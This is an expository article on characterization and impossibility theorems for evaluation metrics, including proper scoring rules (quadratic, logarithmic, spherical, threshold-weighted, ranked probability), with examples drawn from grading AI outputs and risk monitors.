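# Axioms for evaluation metrics and what they rule out in AI oversight

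## What a characterization theorem says

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns the output of an AI system into a grade, which can be a number, a pass or fail, or a place in a ranking. Examples include the share of exam questions a model answers correctly and the penalty a forecasting system receives for giving a low probability to something that then happened. An overseer is a person or organisation that grades AI outputs and uses the grades to decide which model to release and which behaviour to reinforce in training. The grader, which assigns the grade, may be a human, a program or another model.

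Most tasks can be evaluated with many metrics, and the metrics disagree. One way to choose is to write down conditions that a metric must satisfy in every case, then work out which metrics satisfy them all. Such a condition is called an axiom. Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025), in *What's in an axiom?*, point out that an axiom in voting theory is "obviously desirable" rather than "obviously true", as it is in logic. Mathematics cannot show that a property is desirable, so someone has to argue for it, and others may reject it.

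A characterization theorem proves that exactly one metric, or one family of metrics, satisfies a list of axioms. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) recounts an early example from 1930, when Kolmogorov and Nagumo independently characterized a family of averages. An impossibility theorem proves that no metric satisfies all the axioms on a list. The best known is Kenneth Arrow's, on merging several rankings into one.

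Both kinds of theorem exclude metrics in the same way. Any metric other than the one the theorem singles out must break at least one of the axioms, so anyone who wants to use it has to say which axiom they reject. The theorem shows what each choice of metric gives up, but not that an excluded metric is bad. In *What are axiomatizations good for?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019) write that an axiomatization helps people understand "what they buy" when they adopt a model.

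A single axiom can exclude a metric. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) considers tests of logical reasoning that count only how often a language model endorses both a statement and its negation. A model that always abstains never contradicts itself, so it gets the best possible score even though it is useless. An axiom requiring metrics to penalise systematic abstention excludes every test of this kind.

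Impossibility theorems leave a harder choice, because they force us to give up a reasonable property. In *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022) studied metrics that compare predicted labels with true ones. Among other properties, they wanted random guessing to earn the same expected score whatever mix of labels the guesser uses. Plain accuracy lacks this property. If 90% of messages are harmless, random labels that call 90% of them harmless are right 82% of the time, while random labels that call half of them harmless are right 50% of the time. They also wanted the metric to convert into a distance, so that two labellings close to a third could not be far from each other. They proved that for two-class problems no metric has every property on their list, because these two conflict. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary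 correlation between predicted and true labels, becomes acceptable if we drop the distance requirement. If we keep that requirement but let the expected score for random guessing be only approximately constant, we can use the arccosine of the coefficient instead.

### Combining two grades

A characterization small enough to prove in a few lines shows the same mechanism. Suppose that one grader marks an answer for helpfulness and another marks it for safety, each from 0 to 10, and that the overseer wants a single grade. Write A(x, y) for the combined grade, and ask for four things:

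- Additivity: A(x + x′, y + y′) = A(x, y) + A(x′, y′). Combining the grades of each answer and then adding gives the same total as adding first and combining afterwards.
- Continuity: a small change in either grade changes the combined grade only a little.
- Symmetry: A(x, y) = A(y, x).
- Agreement: A(x, x) = x. If both graders give 7, the combined grade is 7.

These axioms leave only the mean. We let the grades be any real numbers so that sums stay on the scale. Adding the pair (x, y) to its mirror image (y, x) gives (x + y, x + y). By additivity, A(x, y) + A(y, x) = A(x + y, x + y), and by agreement the right-hand side is x + y. By symmetry the two terms on the left are equal, so A(x, y) = (x + y)/2. Conversely, the mean clearly satisfies all four axioms.

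According to *An Axiomatisation of Error Intolerant Estimation* (2024), it is customary to prove two further claims about a list of axioms: that something satisfies all of them, and that none of them is redundant. Here the mean satisfies all four axioms, but continuity is redundant because the proof never used it. The other three are all needed. Without symmetry, a weighted mean such as 0.7x + 0.3y also satisfies the remaining axioms; without agreement, the plain sum x + y does; and without additivity, the minimum, the maximum and many other rules do.

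The mean gives (9, 1) and (5, 5) the same grade, 5. If the 1 is a safety grade, given because the answer helpfully explains how to make a poison, most overseers would not want a tie. The minimum gives the two answers 1 and 5. It is continuous and symmetric, and it returns x for (x, x), but it is not additive, since min(9, 1) + min(1, 9) is 2 while min(10, 10) is 10. An overseer who cares about the worst grade therefore needs to reject only the additivity axiom.

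Rejecting additivity has a drawback, though a tolerable one. With the mean, the total over a thousand answers is the same whether a clerk adds up by answer or by criterion, and with the minimum it is not. But additivity also means that a point gained anywhere cancels a point lost anywhere else. In *The Mean*, Gray and Vogt (2012) found all the usual axioms for averages reasonable except this one, which they called "much too restrictive". They object that the axiom must still hold after someone reorders one of the two sets of data. In the grading case, additivity and symmetry together force A(10, 10) = A(18, 2). Over two answers, a system with one low mark on helpfulness and one on safety then gets the same overall grade as a system with both low marks on safety.

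Which axiom the overseer must reject depends on which axioms the theorem assumes. Gray and Vogt also derive the mean of two numbers from symmetry, translation invariance (adding c to both grades adds c to the result) and homogeneity (multiplying both grades by any number, including a negative one, multiplies the result by it). Translation invariance and homogeneity make the result for any pair equal to its midpoint plus a multiple of A(−1, 1). Symmetry and multiplication by −1 then make A(−1, 1) equal to its own negative, so it is zero. The minimum satisfies all of these axioms except homogeneity for negative multipliers, because reversing the scale turns the worst grade into the best. Someone who defends the minimum against this second theorem is saying that losses and gains should not count alike, which is perhaps a more natural position than rejecting additivity.

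A result in Marichal shows that the minimum, the maximum and the mean are the only rules for combining grades that meet four requirements. The combined grade must ignore who gave which grade, never fall when a grade rises, and adjust to match any change of unit or zero point. A square table of grades must also give the same final result whether one combines along the rows first or down the columns first. Adding additivity as a requirement leaves only the mean. Marichal warns that some characterizations are trivial because an axiom already contains the answer, and additivity comes close to that. The three-way result is more informative because it leaves the overseer to choose whether the worst grade, the best grade or the average should decide.

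An overseer who declines to weigh the grades cannot rank every pair of systems. *Combining Evaluation Metrics via the Unanimous Improvement Ratio* (2014) proves that only one ordering respects monotonicity and agrees with every weighting of the metrics. That ordering is unanimous improvement, where one system beats another only if it does so on every metric. It does not rank (9, 1) against (5, 5), so no complete ranking of systems is independent of the weights.

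A single counterexample shows that a formula violates an axiom, but this test is awkward to apply to an AI system that answers differently each time. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests instead running the system on many inputs and recording how often it violates the axiom. Even a perfect record would prove little about the system's quality. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes checking language models against axioms of rational belief and choice, which requires no labelled data. The check catches a model that gives probability 0.6 to both an event and its opposite, and so would pay 1.20 for a pair of bets that always returns 1. A model that gives 0.99 and 0.01 passes even if it has the two the wrong way round, and Andrews acknowledges that coherent beliefs and goals can both be terrible.

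### A severity scale and the notation for forecasts

Many of the outcomes that matter in oversight are harms of different sizes. A scale of harmless, minor, serious and catastrophic gives only their order. If the levels are numbered 0, 1, 2 and 3, a system that caused one harmless and one catastrophic outcome has a mean severity of 1.5, better than the 2 of a system that caused two serious ones. If they are numbered 0, 1, 10 and 100, which keeps the same order, the means are 50 and 10, and the second system does better. Judged by its worst outcome, the second system does better under both numberings. Marichal reports that if a combined grade must be symmetric, never fall when an input rises, and remain valid under every renumbering that keeps the order, it can only be the input at some fixed rank, from the smallest to the largest. An overseer who averages severities therefore has to justify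 the numbers assigned to the levels, as well as the decision to average them.

Often the overseer grades a forecast of the outcome, for instance a model's estimate of how much harm an action would do. Four definitions recur, and the first three follow Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*:

- A probability report gives each of n possible outcomes a probability: p = (p₁, …, pₙ), with every pᵢ ≥ 0 and p₁ + … + pₙ = 1.
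- A scoring rule S(p, i) grades the report p once outcome i has occurred. It is a loss, so lower is better. The expected score of p, for someone whose true belief is q, is S(p, q) = q₁S(p, 1) + … + qₙS(p, n).
- A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the honest report has the best expected score: S(q, q) < S(p, q) whenever p ≠ q.
- A reward is a grade that training pushes upwards. For a forecast it is the loss with its sign changed: R(p, i) = −S(p, i).

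A loss function can easily fail to be strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that an action has an 80% chance of being harmless, and the loss is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if harmless, 0 if not). Reporting 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, while reporting 1 has an expected loss of only 0.2, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. If the loss is the square of the gap, the expected losses are 0.16 and 0.2, and the honest report does better. Many scoring rules are strictly proper, however, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that these rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Choosing among them requires further axioms, such as those the economist Reinhard Selten used to single out the squared-error rule.

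### Order, distance and irrelevant options

Three value choices recur in these axioms: whether a metric should ignore order, distance, or irrelevant options. Each phrase covers several different requirements, and an argument for one requirement seldom supports the others.

"Order" can refer to the labels of outcomes. Relabelling symmetry requires that renaming or reordering the possible outcomes leave the score unchanged, which suits a list of animals better than it suits the severity scale. Similar axioms in voting theory are Anonymity, which treats all voters alike, and Neutrality, which treats all candidates alike. (In Selten's work on scoring rules, neutrality instead means that the penalty for predicting p when q is true equals the penalty for predicting q when p is true.) "Order" can also refer to presentation. A judge who sees two answers side by side should not favour one because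 it came first, and probably no overseer would object to that requirement. The third sense is order in time, which can matter. An agent that asks for permission and then deletes the files takes the same two steps as one that deletes the files and then asks. A reward that ignores earlier history may be the same for both, so the axioms behind reward for long tasks are relevant to this problem.

Distance means different things for outcomes, texts and rankings. Among outcomes, harmless is three steps from catastrophic and serious is one step from it, and a scoring rule may or may not penalize the larger miss more. Between texts, distance may be the number of words that differ, in which case "the drug is safe" and "the drug is unsafe" are only one word apart. Two rankings are far apart if they put many pairs in opposite order. For example, A, B, C differs from B, A, C in one pair and from C, B,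 A in all three.

In mathematics, a "metric" is a distance that is never negative, is zero only between identical things, is the same in both directions, and is never greater than the distance by way of a third point. An evaluation metric need not meet these conditions. *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures* (2023) shows that a measure of search quality yields a distance that meets them when it gives every possible ranking of results a different value. Otherwise it yields a weaker kind of distance, which can be zero between different rankings.

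Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the usual name for an axiom that forbids an irrelevant option from changing scores or comparisons, but its exact form differs between theorems. The irrelevant option may be an outcome that cannot happen. For example, adding a fifth severity level to which every forecaster gives probability zero should arguably leave their scores unchanged. The option may also be an extra rival, such as a third model that joins a leaderboard and might change how the first two compare.

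The added option may also be a duplicate, such as a paraphrase of an answer already in the pool or a second test of a skill that another test covers. Suppose one model scores 9 on coding and 1 on safety, and another scores the reverse. Both average 5. Adding a copy of the coding test changes the averages to 6.3 and 3.7, even though the copy adds no information about either model. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) addresses this problem for collections of benchmarks with axioms for weights that depend on the distances between items. An overseer can reasonably want to prevent duplicates from changing the result and still want a new, distinct option to count.

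## Choosing a score for probability reports

Strict propriety excludes scores that reward exaggeration, but infinitely many scoring rules remain. Three of them are especially popular. Write |p|² for p₁² + … + pₙ². If the report is p and outcome i occurs, the losses are:

- Quadratic rule, also called the Brier score: S(p, i) = 1 − 2pᵢ + |p|². This is the sum of the squared gaps between the report and the result, where the outcome that occurred counts as 1 and every other outcome as 0.
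- Logarithmic rule: S(p, i) = −ln pᵢ.
- Spherical rule: S(p, i) = −pᵢ/|p|.

Suppose a model reports a 70% chance that an action is harmless, 20% that it does minor harm, 10% that it does serious harm and 0% that it is catastrophic. If the action turns out harmless, the loss is 0.14 under the quadratic rule, 0.36 under the logarithmic rule and −0.95 under the spherical rule. If it turns out catastrophic, the losses are 1.54, infinity and 0. The rules use different units, so losses are comparable only within one rule. The loss cannot exceed 2 under the quadratic rule or 0 under the spherical rule, but it has no finite limit under the logarithmic rule.

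The rules differ in how much they penalize a wrong report. The excess loss D(p, q) = S(p, q) − S(q, q) is the average extra loss from reporting p when the truth is q. For the quadratic rule, it is the squared distance (p₁ − q₁)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)². For the logarithmic rule, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, q₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + … + qₙ ln(qₙ/pₙ). For the spherical rule, it is |q|(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the vectors p and q. All three are zero only when p = q. The axioms in this section concern how D should behave when p ≠ q.

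### Selten's theorem

In 1998 Selten proved that only the quadratic rule satisfies four axioms, apart from changes of unit and zero point. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, calls them "reasonably intuitive". In the notation used here they are:

- Symmetry: reordering the outcomes leaves the score unchanged.
- Elongation invariance: adding an outcome to which the report gives probability zero changes no existing score.
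- Incentive compatibility: the rule is strictly proper.
- Neutrality: D(p, q) = D(q, p).

The proof is easier to follow with the rewards R(p, i) than with losses. We assume that rewards are finite, and R(p, q) denotes the average reward when q is the true distribution. By symmetry, the reward for a report that is certain of one outcome depends on whether the report is right, but not on which outcome it names or which one occurs. By elongation invariance, the reward also doesn't depend on how many outcomes there are. Incentive compatibility makes the reward for being right larger than the reward for being wrong, so we can choose the unit and zero point that make them 1 and −1.

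Now compare any report p with the report that is certain of outcome i. If i is bound to happen, reporting p instead of certainty costs 1 − R(p, i). If p is the truth, reporting certainty earns 1 with probability pᵢ and −1 otherwise, an average of 2pᵢ − 1, so it costs R(p, p) − 2pᵢ + 1. Neutrality makes the two costs equal, which gives

R(p, i) = 2pᵢ − R(p, p).

Averaging both sides over the outcomes, with weights pᵢ, gives R(p, p) = 2|p|² − R(p, p), so R(p, p) = |p|². The reward is therefore 2pᵢ − |p|², which is the quadratic rule with its sign changed and 1 added. Conversely, the quadratic rule satisfies all four axioms, because its excess loss is a squared distance.

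The proof uses incentive compatibility only to establish that a report that is certain and right scores higher than one that is certain and wrong. If the two scored equally, the same algebra would give a constant score, and if the wrong report scored higher, it would give the quadratic rule with its sign reversed. Everything else about honest reporting follows from neutrality, which the proof applies only to pairs in which one of the two distributions is certain.

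So an overseer who doubts the conclusion should look at neutrality. Selten had in mind the comparison of scientific theories, where it seems fair that the penalty for confusing two theories should not depend on which is true. But underestimating the risk of harm has different consequences from overestimating it. If one monitor reports a 0.01% chance of disaster when the truth is 1%, and another reports 1% when the truth is 0.01%, the quadratic rule gives both the same excess loss. Under the logarithmic rule, the excess loss is 0.036 for the first monitor and 0.009 for the second, so the penalty for understating the risk is almost four times as large.

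With more than two outcomes, neutrality alone does not single out the quadratic rule. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, under mild conditions, the proper rules with a symmetric excess loss are the kernel scores, which are a large family. Some of them penalize a near miss less than other errors, and requiring symmetry between labels rules those out. For yes/no outcomes, neutrality is enough. Leonard Savage showed this in 1971, according to Bickel's *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (2007).

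### Locality and the logarithmic rule

Replacing neutrality with locality leads to a different rule. Locality requires that the loss depend only on which outcome occurred and the probability the report gave it. With three or more outcomes, the only strictly proper rules with this property have the form

S(p, i) = aᵢ − λ ln pᵢ, with λ > 0.

The constants aᵢ are the same for every forecaster, so they don't affect comparisons between forecasters. Bickel credits the theorem to Shuford and colleagues (1966), while *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2012) cites a 1979 paper by José Bernardo.

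For smooth rules and positive probabilities, the proof needs only calculus. Because the rule is local, we can write the loss when outcome i occurs as sᵢ(pᵢ). If q is the true distribution, the expected loss q₁s₁(p₁) + … + qₙsₙ(pₙ) must be lowest at p = q. At that point, moving a small amount of reported probability from one outcome to another does not change the expected loss to first order, so qᵢsᵢ′(qᵢ) is the same for every outcome i.

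If we hold q₁ fixed and move probability from outcome 3 to outcome 2, the value for outcome 1 doesn't change, so the values for outcomes 2 and 3 can't change either, even though q₂ and q₃ have. So x·s₂′(x) is constant for x between 0 and 1 − q₁, and since we can take q₁ as small as we like, it is constant for all x between 0 and 1. The same argument applies to the other outcomes, with the same constant. If we call that constant −λ, integrating gives sᵢ(x) = aᵢ − λ ln x, and λ must be positive because the score is strictly proper.

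The argument fails with two outcomes because there is no third outcome to offset a change in q₂, so q₁ must change too. The only remaining condition is x·s₁′(x) = (1 − x)·s₂′(1 − x), which many functions satisfy. For example, the quadratic loss for two outcomes is 2(1 − pᵢ)², which is local because it depends only on pᵢ, and it makes both sides of the condition equal −4x(1 − x). Every yes/no rule is local, since the probability of "no" is always one minus the probability of "yes". An overseer who asks only yes/no questions therefore cannot use locality to choose a rule.

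With more outcomes, uniqueness requires strict locality, where the loss depends only on the probability of the outcome that occurred. Dawid and colleagues also let the loss depend on the probabilities of outcomes listed as its neighbours. On the severity scale, the neighbours of "serious" might be "minor" and "catastrophic". This allows many proper rules, some of which need only the ratios between probabilities. In *Proper local scoring rules*, Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012) also find many proper rules for continuous quantities when the loss may depend on the slope and curvature of the forecast density at the outcome.

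The logarithmic rule satisfies Selten's other three axioms, so for three or more outcomes, choosing between it and the quadratic rule means choosing between locality and neutrality. The spherical rule has neither property, because its loss depends on every probability through |p|, and swapping p and q in its excess loss replaces |q| with |p|. It also has a characterization theorem, which Waghmare and Ziegel attribute to a 2009 paper by Jose, so having such a theorem doesn't favor any of the three rules.

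### A 1% chance of disaster

The conflict is sharpest for rare events. Suppose the true chance of disaster is 1%. One monitor reports 0.01% and another reports 1.99%. Both are off by 0.99 percentage points, so their excess quadratic losses are equal, about 0.0002. Their excess logarithmic losses are 0.0362 and 0.0031, so the logarithmic score penalizes the underestimate about 12 times as much.

Selten considered this a fault and called it hypersensitivity. If the disaster has a 1% chance, a forecaster who reports that it is impossible is wrong by one percentage point, and another who reports a 50% chance is wrong by 49. Under the quadratic rule, the second forecaster's excess loss is 2,401 times the first's. Under the logarithmic rule, the second's excess loss is 0.64 and the first's is infinite. A scientist comparing two theories would probably agree with Selten that the first forecaster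 knows more about the world.

An overseer may still prefer the 50% monitor. A report of zero implies that nobody ever needs to check, because no precaution is justified against a disaster that cannot happen. Relying on the 50% monitor wastes a lot of effort but keeps the precautions in place. The infinite penalty reflects the view that no other merit can make up for calling a possible disaster impossible.

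The logarithmic score penalizes very low reports less than the word "hypersensitivity" suggests. If the true chance is 1%, a low report has to fall to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, less than one in 10³⁰, before its expected loss matches that of reporting 50%. The more practical difficulty is that a few outcomes can dominate the total. If 100 independent actions each carry a 1% risk of disaster, there is a 37% chance that no disaster occurs, and the 0.01% monitor then scores better than the honest one under every strictly proper rule. If one disaster does occur, it accounts for more than 99% of the 0.01% monitor's total logarithmic loss.

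Greenberg raises this objection in discussing an app that trains people to give calibrated probabilities. Users who can never recover from one bad prediction may lose motivation, and comparisons between forecasters may depend on their one or two worst predictions. Motivation matters little to an overseer deciding which model to release, but the second point applies fully. One response is to treat every report below 0.1% as 0.1%. This caps the penalty but gives reports of 0.1% and zero the same score.

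### The case for looking only at what happened

Defenders of locality point to comparisons that seem unfair without it. Suppose an action does serious harm. Forecaster A had given 50% to serious and 50% to catastrophic, while forecaster B had given 40% to serious and 20% to each of the other three levels. A gave more probability to what happened, yet B scores better under both the quadratic and spherical rules. The quadratic losses are 0.50 for A and 0.48 for B. The gap can be much larger. If A had given 10% to serious and 90% to minor, and B had given 1% to serious and 33% to each other level, the quadratic losses would be 1.62 for A and 1.31 for B, even though A gave ten times as much probability to what happened.

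Bickel expects students graded this way to find it unfair. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) calls a rule "implausible" if it permits such reversals no matter how many times larger the better probability was. It recommends including the logarithmic score in every evaluation of probability forecasts.

The reversals arise because the quadratic rule adds a penalty for concentrating the remaining probability on one wrong outcome, and this penalty is the same whichever wrong outcome that is. The rule is strictly proper, so the reversals give no one an incentive to lie. An overseer might want the extra penalty for A's 50% on catastrophe, which could have triggered an expensive shutdown, but the rule would have penalized A equally for putting that 50% on "harmless", which might have led to no precautions at all.

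The logarithmic rule also measures evidence. The sum of a forecaster's losses is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole record of outcomes. The difference between two forecasters' totals therefore measures how strongly the record favours one over the other. Du expresses this difference in bits, using base-2 logarithms. If one forecaster gives every observed outcome twice the probability its rival does, it gains one bit per question, and after ten questions the record is 1,024 times as probable under its forecasts as under its rival's.

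Under the logarithmic rule, the total loss is also the same whether the overseer asks one question or splits it in two. Suppose a model reports a 10% chance of harm and a 50% chance that any harm is serious. If serious harm occurs, the two losses add up to −ln 0.1 − ln 0.5, which equals the loss for reporting a 5% chance of serious harm directly. The quadratic rule lacks this property, so whoever writes the questions can affect the total by splitting or combining them.

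Averaging over many ordinary questions removes most of the difference between quadratic and logarithmic rankings. Bickel rescored five years of exams at Stanford, in which 1,030 students had assigned probabilities to the four possible answers to each of 15 questions. The rank correlation between quadratic and logarithmic totals was 0.991, but on single questions it fell as low as 0.906. In an older experiment that Bickel reviews, 72 people forecast stock prices in ten sessions, and the correlation between the two rules ranged from 0.768 to 0.938 within sessions. Exam questions with four listed answers include nothing like a disaster with a 1% chance, so these correlations offer little reassurance about monitors of rare harm.

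Strict propriety guarantees honesty only from forecasters who care solely about their average score. In one published calculation, a forecaster who believed an event had a 90% chance but did not value every point equally did best under the quadratic rule by reporting about 64%. Bickel studied forecasters with exponential utility, a standard form of risk preference, and found that the logarithmic rule often distorted their reports least. Bickel gives this as a further reason to favour the logarithmic rule, although most distortions were minor under any rule.

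Forecasting platforms use different scoring rules. Waghmare and Ziegel reported in 2025 that Metaculus uses the logarithmic score and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. Metaculus also runs the FutureEval contests for AI forecasters. If one bot gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and the event happens, the second bot's logarithmic loss is higher by 2.3, which is as large as the total loss of a bot that gave the event 10%. Under the single-gap form of the Brier score, the two bots lose 0.980 and 0.998.

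### Weights on decision thresholds

For yes/no outcomes, an overseer can build a scoring rule from its own decision threshold instead of picking a ready-made one. Suppose the overseer blocks an action whenever the reported probability of harm, s, is at least some threshold t. The penalty is t for blocking a harmless action and 1 − t for allowing a harmful one. If the true probability of harm is q, the expected penalty is q(1 − t) for allowing the action and (1 − q)t for blocking it, so blocking is better exactly when q is above t. A threshold of 1% therefore suits an overseer who considers a missed harm 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

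Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that every proper scoring rule for yes/no outcomes, under mild conditions, is a weighted mixture of these costs over all thresholds. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) writes the loss as

∫ w(t) L_t(s, y) dt, with t running from 0 to 1,

where y is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if not, L_t is the cost at threshold t, and the weight w(t) is never negative. Conversely, every such mixture is proper, and it is strictly proper if no range of thresholds has zero weight. *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) gives a related formula that requires no continuity assumptions.

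The weights show how much each rule counts wrong decisions at each threshold t. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) lists a constant weight of 2 for the quadratic rule and a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) for the logarithmic rule. We can check both by integration. If harm occurs, the decision is wrong at every threshold above s. The quadratic loss is then the integral of 2(1 − t) from s to 1, which is (1 − s)². The logarithmic loss is the integral of 1/t over the same range, which is −ln s.

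The logarithmic rule gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%, while the quadratic rule weights the two equally. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes the logarithmic weights as uniform in log-odds, which emphasises rare decisions with serious consequences.

This also explains the factor of 12. A report of 0.01% leads to wrong decisions at thresholds between 0.01% and 1%, and a report of 1.99% does so between 1% and 1.99%. At each of these thresholds, the average loss from the mistake is the distance between the threshold and the true 1%. The two ranges are equally wide, so constant weights give equal totals, but the logarithmic weights are much larger in the lower range.

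An overseer who finds the quadratic rule too complacent and the logarithmic rule too volatile can choose weights in between. The weight 1/√t is one possibility:

| Weight at threshold t | Loss if harm occurs | Loss if no harm occurs | Cost of reporting 0.01% relative to 1.99%, when the truth is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (quadratic) | (1 − s)² | s² | 1 |
| 1/√t | 4/3 − 2√s + (2/3)s√s | (2/3)s√s | 3.0 |
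| 1/(t(1 − t)) (logarithmic) | −ln s | −ln(1 − s) | 11.8 |

The middle rule is strictly proper and penalizes the underestimate three times as heavily. Its penalty is at most 4/3 for missing a disaster and 2/3 for a false alarm. The loss has an upper limit whenever the weights have a finite total, but the total of the logarithmic weights is infinite. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) takes the same approach in medicine, using asymmetric weights to evaluate models that predict patients' risks.

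Comparing two hypothetical forecasters is a quick way to test any proposed weights. Suppose that disasters follow 1% of actions and that a safeguard is worth using whenever the risk exceeds 0.5%. One forecaster always reports 0.01%, so the overseer never uses the safeguard. The other always reports 3%, so the overseer always uses it, which is correct. The quadratic rule gives the first forecaster about a quarter of the second's excess loss, and even the weight 1/√t gives the first a slightly lower excess loss. The logarithmic rule gives the first about four times the second's excess loss. For this overseer, the quadratic rule and 1/√t fail the test because they favor the forecaster that leads to the wrong decision, and the weights need to be heavier near 0.5%.

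Familiar metrics with no explicit weights still imply a choice of weights. Plain accuracy puts all the weight on a threshold of 50%, so it treats reports of 2% and 49% the same. The area under the ROC curve, another common metric, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case has a higher reported risk than a randomly chosen harmless one. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) recounts David Hand's result that, for a calibrated classifier, this area also corresponds to an undesirable mixture over cost ratios.

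The mixture formula helps even when the overseer cannot see the reported probability s. The only thing the overseer needs to know about s to compute the loss at threshold t is whether s is at least t, so a yes/no answer at a chosen threshold is enough. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* uses such answers to build an unbiased estimate of the average score.

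Forecasts can also be graded by the decisions they lead to when there are more than two outcomes, although no equally simple list of weights exists. Parry and colleagues note that any decision problem generates a proper rule. The overseer writes down the loss for each combination of action and outcome, takes the action that would be best if the report were true, and scores the forecaster by the resulting loss. If the actions are "allow", "ask a human" and "block", an error in the reported probabilities affects the score only if it changes the action, so such a rule is usually not strictly proper.

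### What scores cannot reveal about tails

Some harms, such as the financial damage from an incident, have no natural upper limit. An overseer may want to know how quickly the probability falls as the damage grows, which statisticians call the tail behavior of the distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that proper scoring rules with finite expected scores cannot reliably separate good forecasts of the tail from bad ones.

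The proof mixes two distributions. Let G be the true distribution and F one with a heavier tail, and let M be the mixture that draws from F with a small probability λ and from G otherwise. However small λ is, F eventually dominates as the damage grows, so M has the wrong tail. But M scores almost as well as the truth. The expected loss when M is true is a weighted average of the losses when G and F are true, so

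(1 − λ)S(M, G) = S(M, M) − λS(M, F).

Because the score is proper, S(M, M) ≤ S(G, M) and S(M, F) ≥ S(F, F). Substituting both and rearranging gives D(M, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × D(G, F). The excess loss D(M, G) therefore shrinks as λ does, even though M's tail stays wrong.

For an overseer, the opposite mistake is more worrying, where the forecast leaves out a heavy tail that really exists. Now G is the forecast and M is the truth. Because the score is proper, S(M, G) is at least S(G, G) and S(M, F) is at least S(F, F), so the excess loss D(G, M) is at most λD(G, F). Suppose that damage in millions of dollars usually follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, but one incident in a thousand comes from a source whose damage is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x^1.5. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who ignores this source loses less than 0.002 per forecast on average,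 but puts the chance of damage above 100 million dollars at about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ when the true chance is about one in a million.

The theorem still applies when a rule gives more weight to large outcomes, because it covers every proper rule whose expected scores are finite. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens the result and concludes that there is "no gain" in using proper scores to assess tail behaviour. The logarithmic rule is exempt in one case that matters here. A forecaster who gives zero probability to a possible event has an infinite expected loss, however rare the event is. This feature, which Selten criticised, lets the rule distinguish "impossible" from "very rare".

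Asking directly for the worst possible damage does not work either. Suppose the worst case is 1 million dollars under one distribution and 10 million under another, and that some score makes the correct answer uniquely best for both. If we mix a tiny amount of the second distribution into the first, the worst case becomes 10 million, but the expected scores barely change, so "1 million" still scores better than the correct answer.

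Less extreme questions can still be scored. Brehmer and Strokorb mention high quantiles, such as the damage that only one incident in a thousand exceeds, and expected shortfall, the average damage among the worst incidents. A score can assess expected shortfall together with the matching quantile. The overseer can also ask for the probability that damage exceeds a stated amount and grade the answer with threshold weights. The main constraint is then data. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that evaluating rare events can take large samples even when a suitable score exists. If only one incident in a million exceeds a given level, a record of a few thousand incidents will usually contain none that do.

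## Scoring when some wrong answers are closer than others

Suppose an action turns out catastrophic on the four-level severity scale. Monitor A had assigned 50% probability to serious and 50% to catastrophic, while monitor B had assigned 50% to harmless and 50% to catastrophic. Most overseers would rather have relied on A, because a serious action also requires precautions. But both monitors receive the same quadratic loss (0.5) and the same logarithmic loss (0.693).

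Any score with relabelling symmetry gives A's and B's reports the same loss, because swapping the labels "harmless" and "serious" turns A's report into B's and leaves the catastrophic outcome unchanged. A local score also gives them the same loss, because it depends only on the probability assigned to what happened, and both monitors assigned 50%. An overseer who wants distance sensitivity therefore has to reject both axioms, which rules out the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules.

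The same tie arises in medicine, where models assign retinal photographs to one of five stages of diabetic eye disease. Galdran (2023) argues in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* that the quadratic and logarithmic scores are poor choices for such tasks, because when the patient is healthy, they penalize a model equally whether it puts its misplaced probability on the mildest stage of disease or the most severe.

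### The ranked probability score

The usual remedy, which Epstein proposed in 1969, is to score running totals. Write Pₖ = p₁ + … + pₖ for the probability that a report gives to level k or below. The ranked probability score is

RPS(p, i) = (P₁ − y₁)² + … + (Pₙ₋₁ − yₙ₋₁)²,

where yₖ is 1 if the outcome i is at level k or below, and 0 otherwise. In the example the outcome is at the top level, so every yₖ is 0:

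| | At most harmless | At most minor | At most serious | Ranked score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Monitor B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Each term is the squared gap between forecast and outcome on a yes/no question, such as "will the harm be at most minor?" Honest reporting minimizes the expected value of every term, and the running totals determine the report, so the score is strictly proper. Its excess loss is the sum of the squared gaps between the running totals of p and q. Swapping p and q leaves that sum unchanged, so the ranked score satisfies Selten's neutrality, although it breaks relabelling symmetry.

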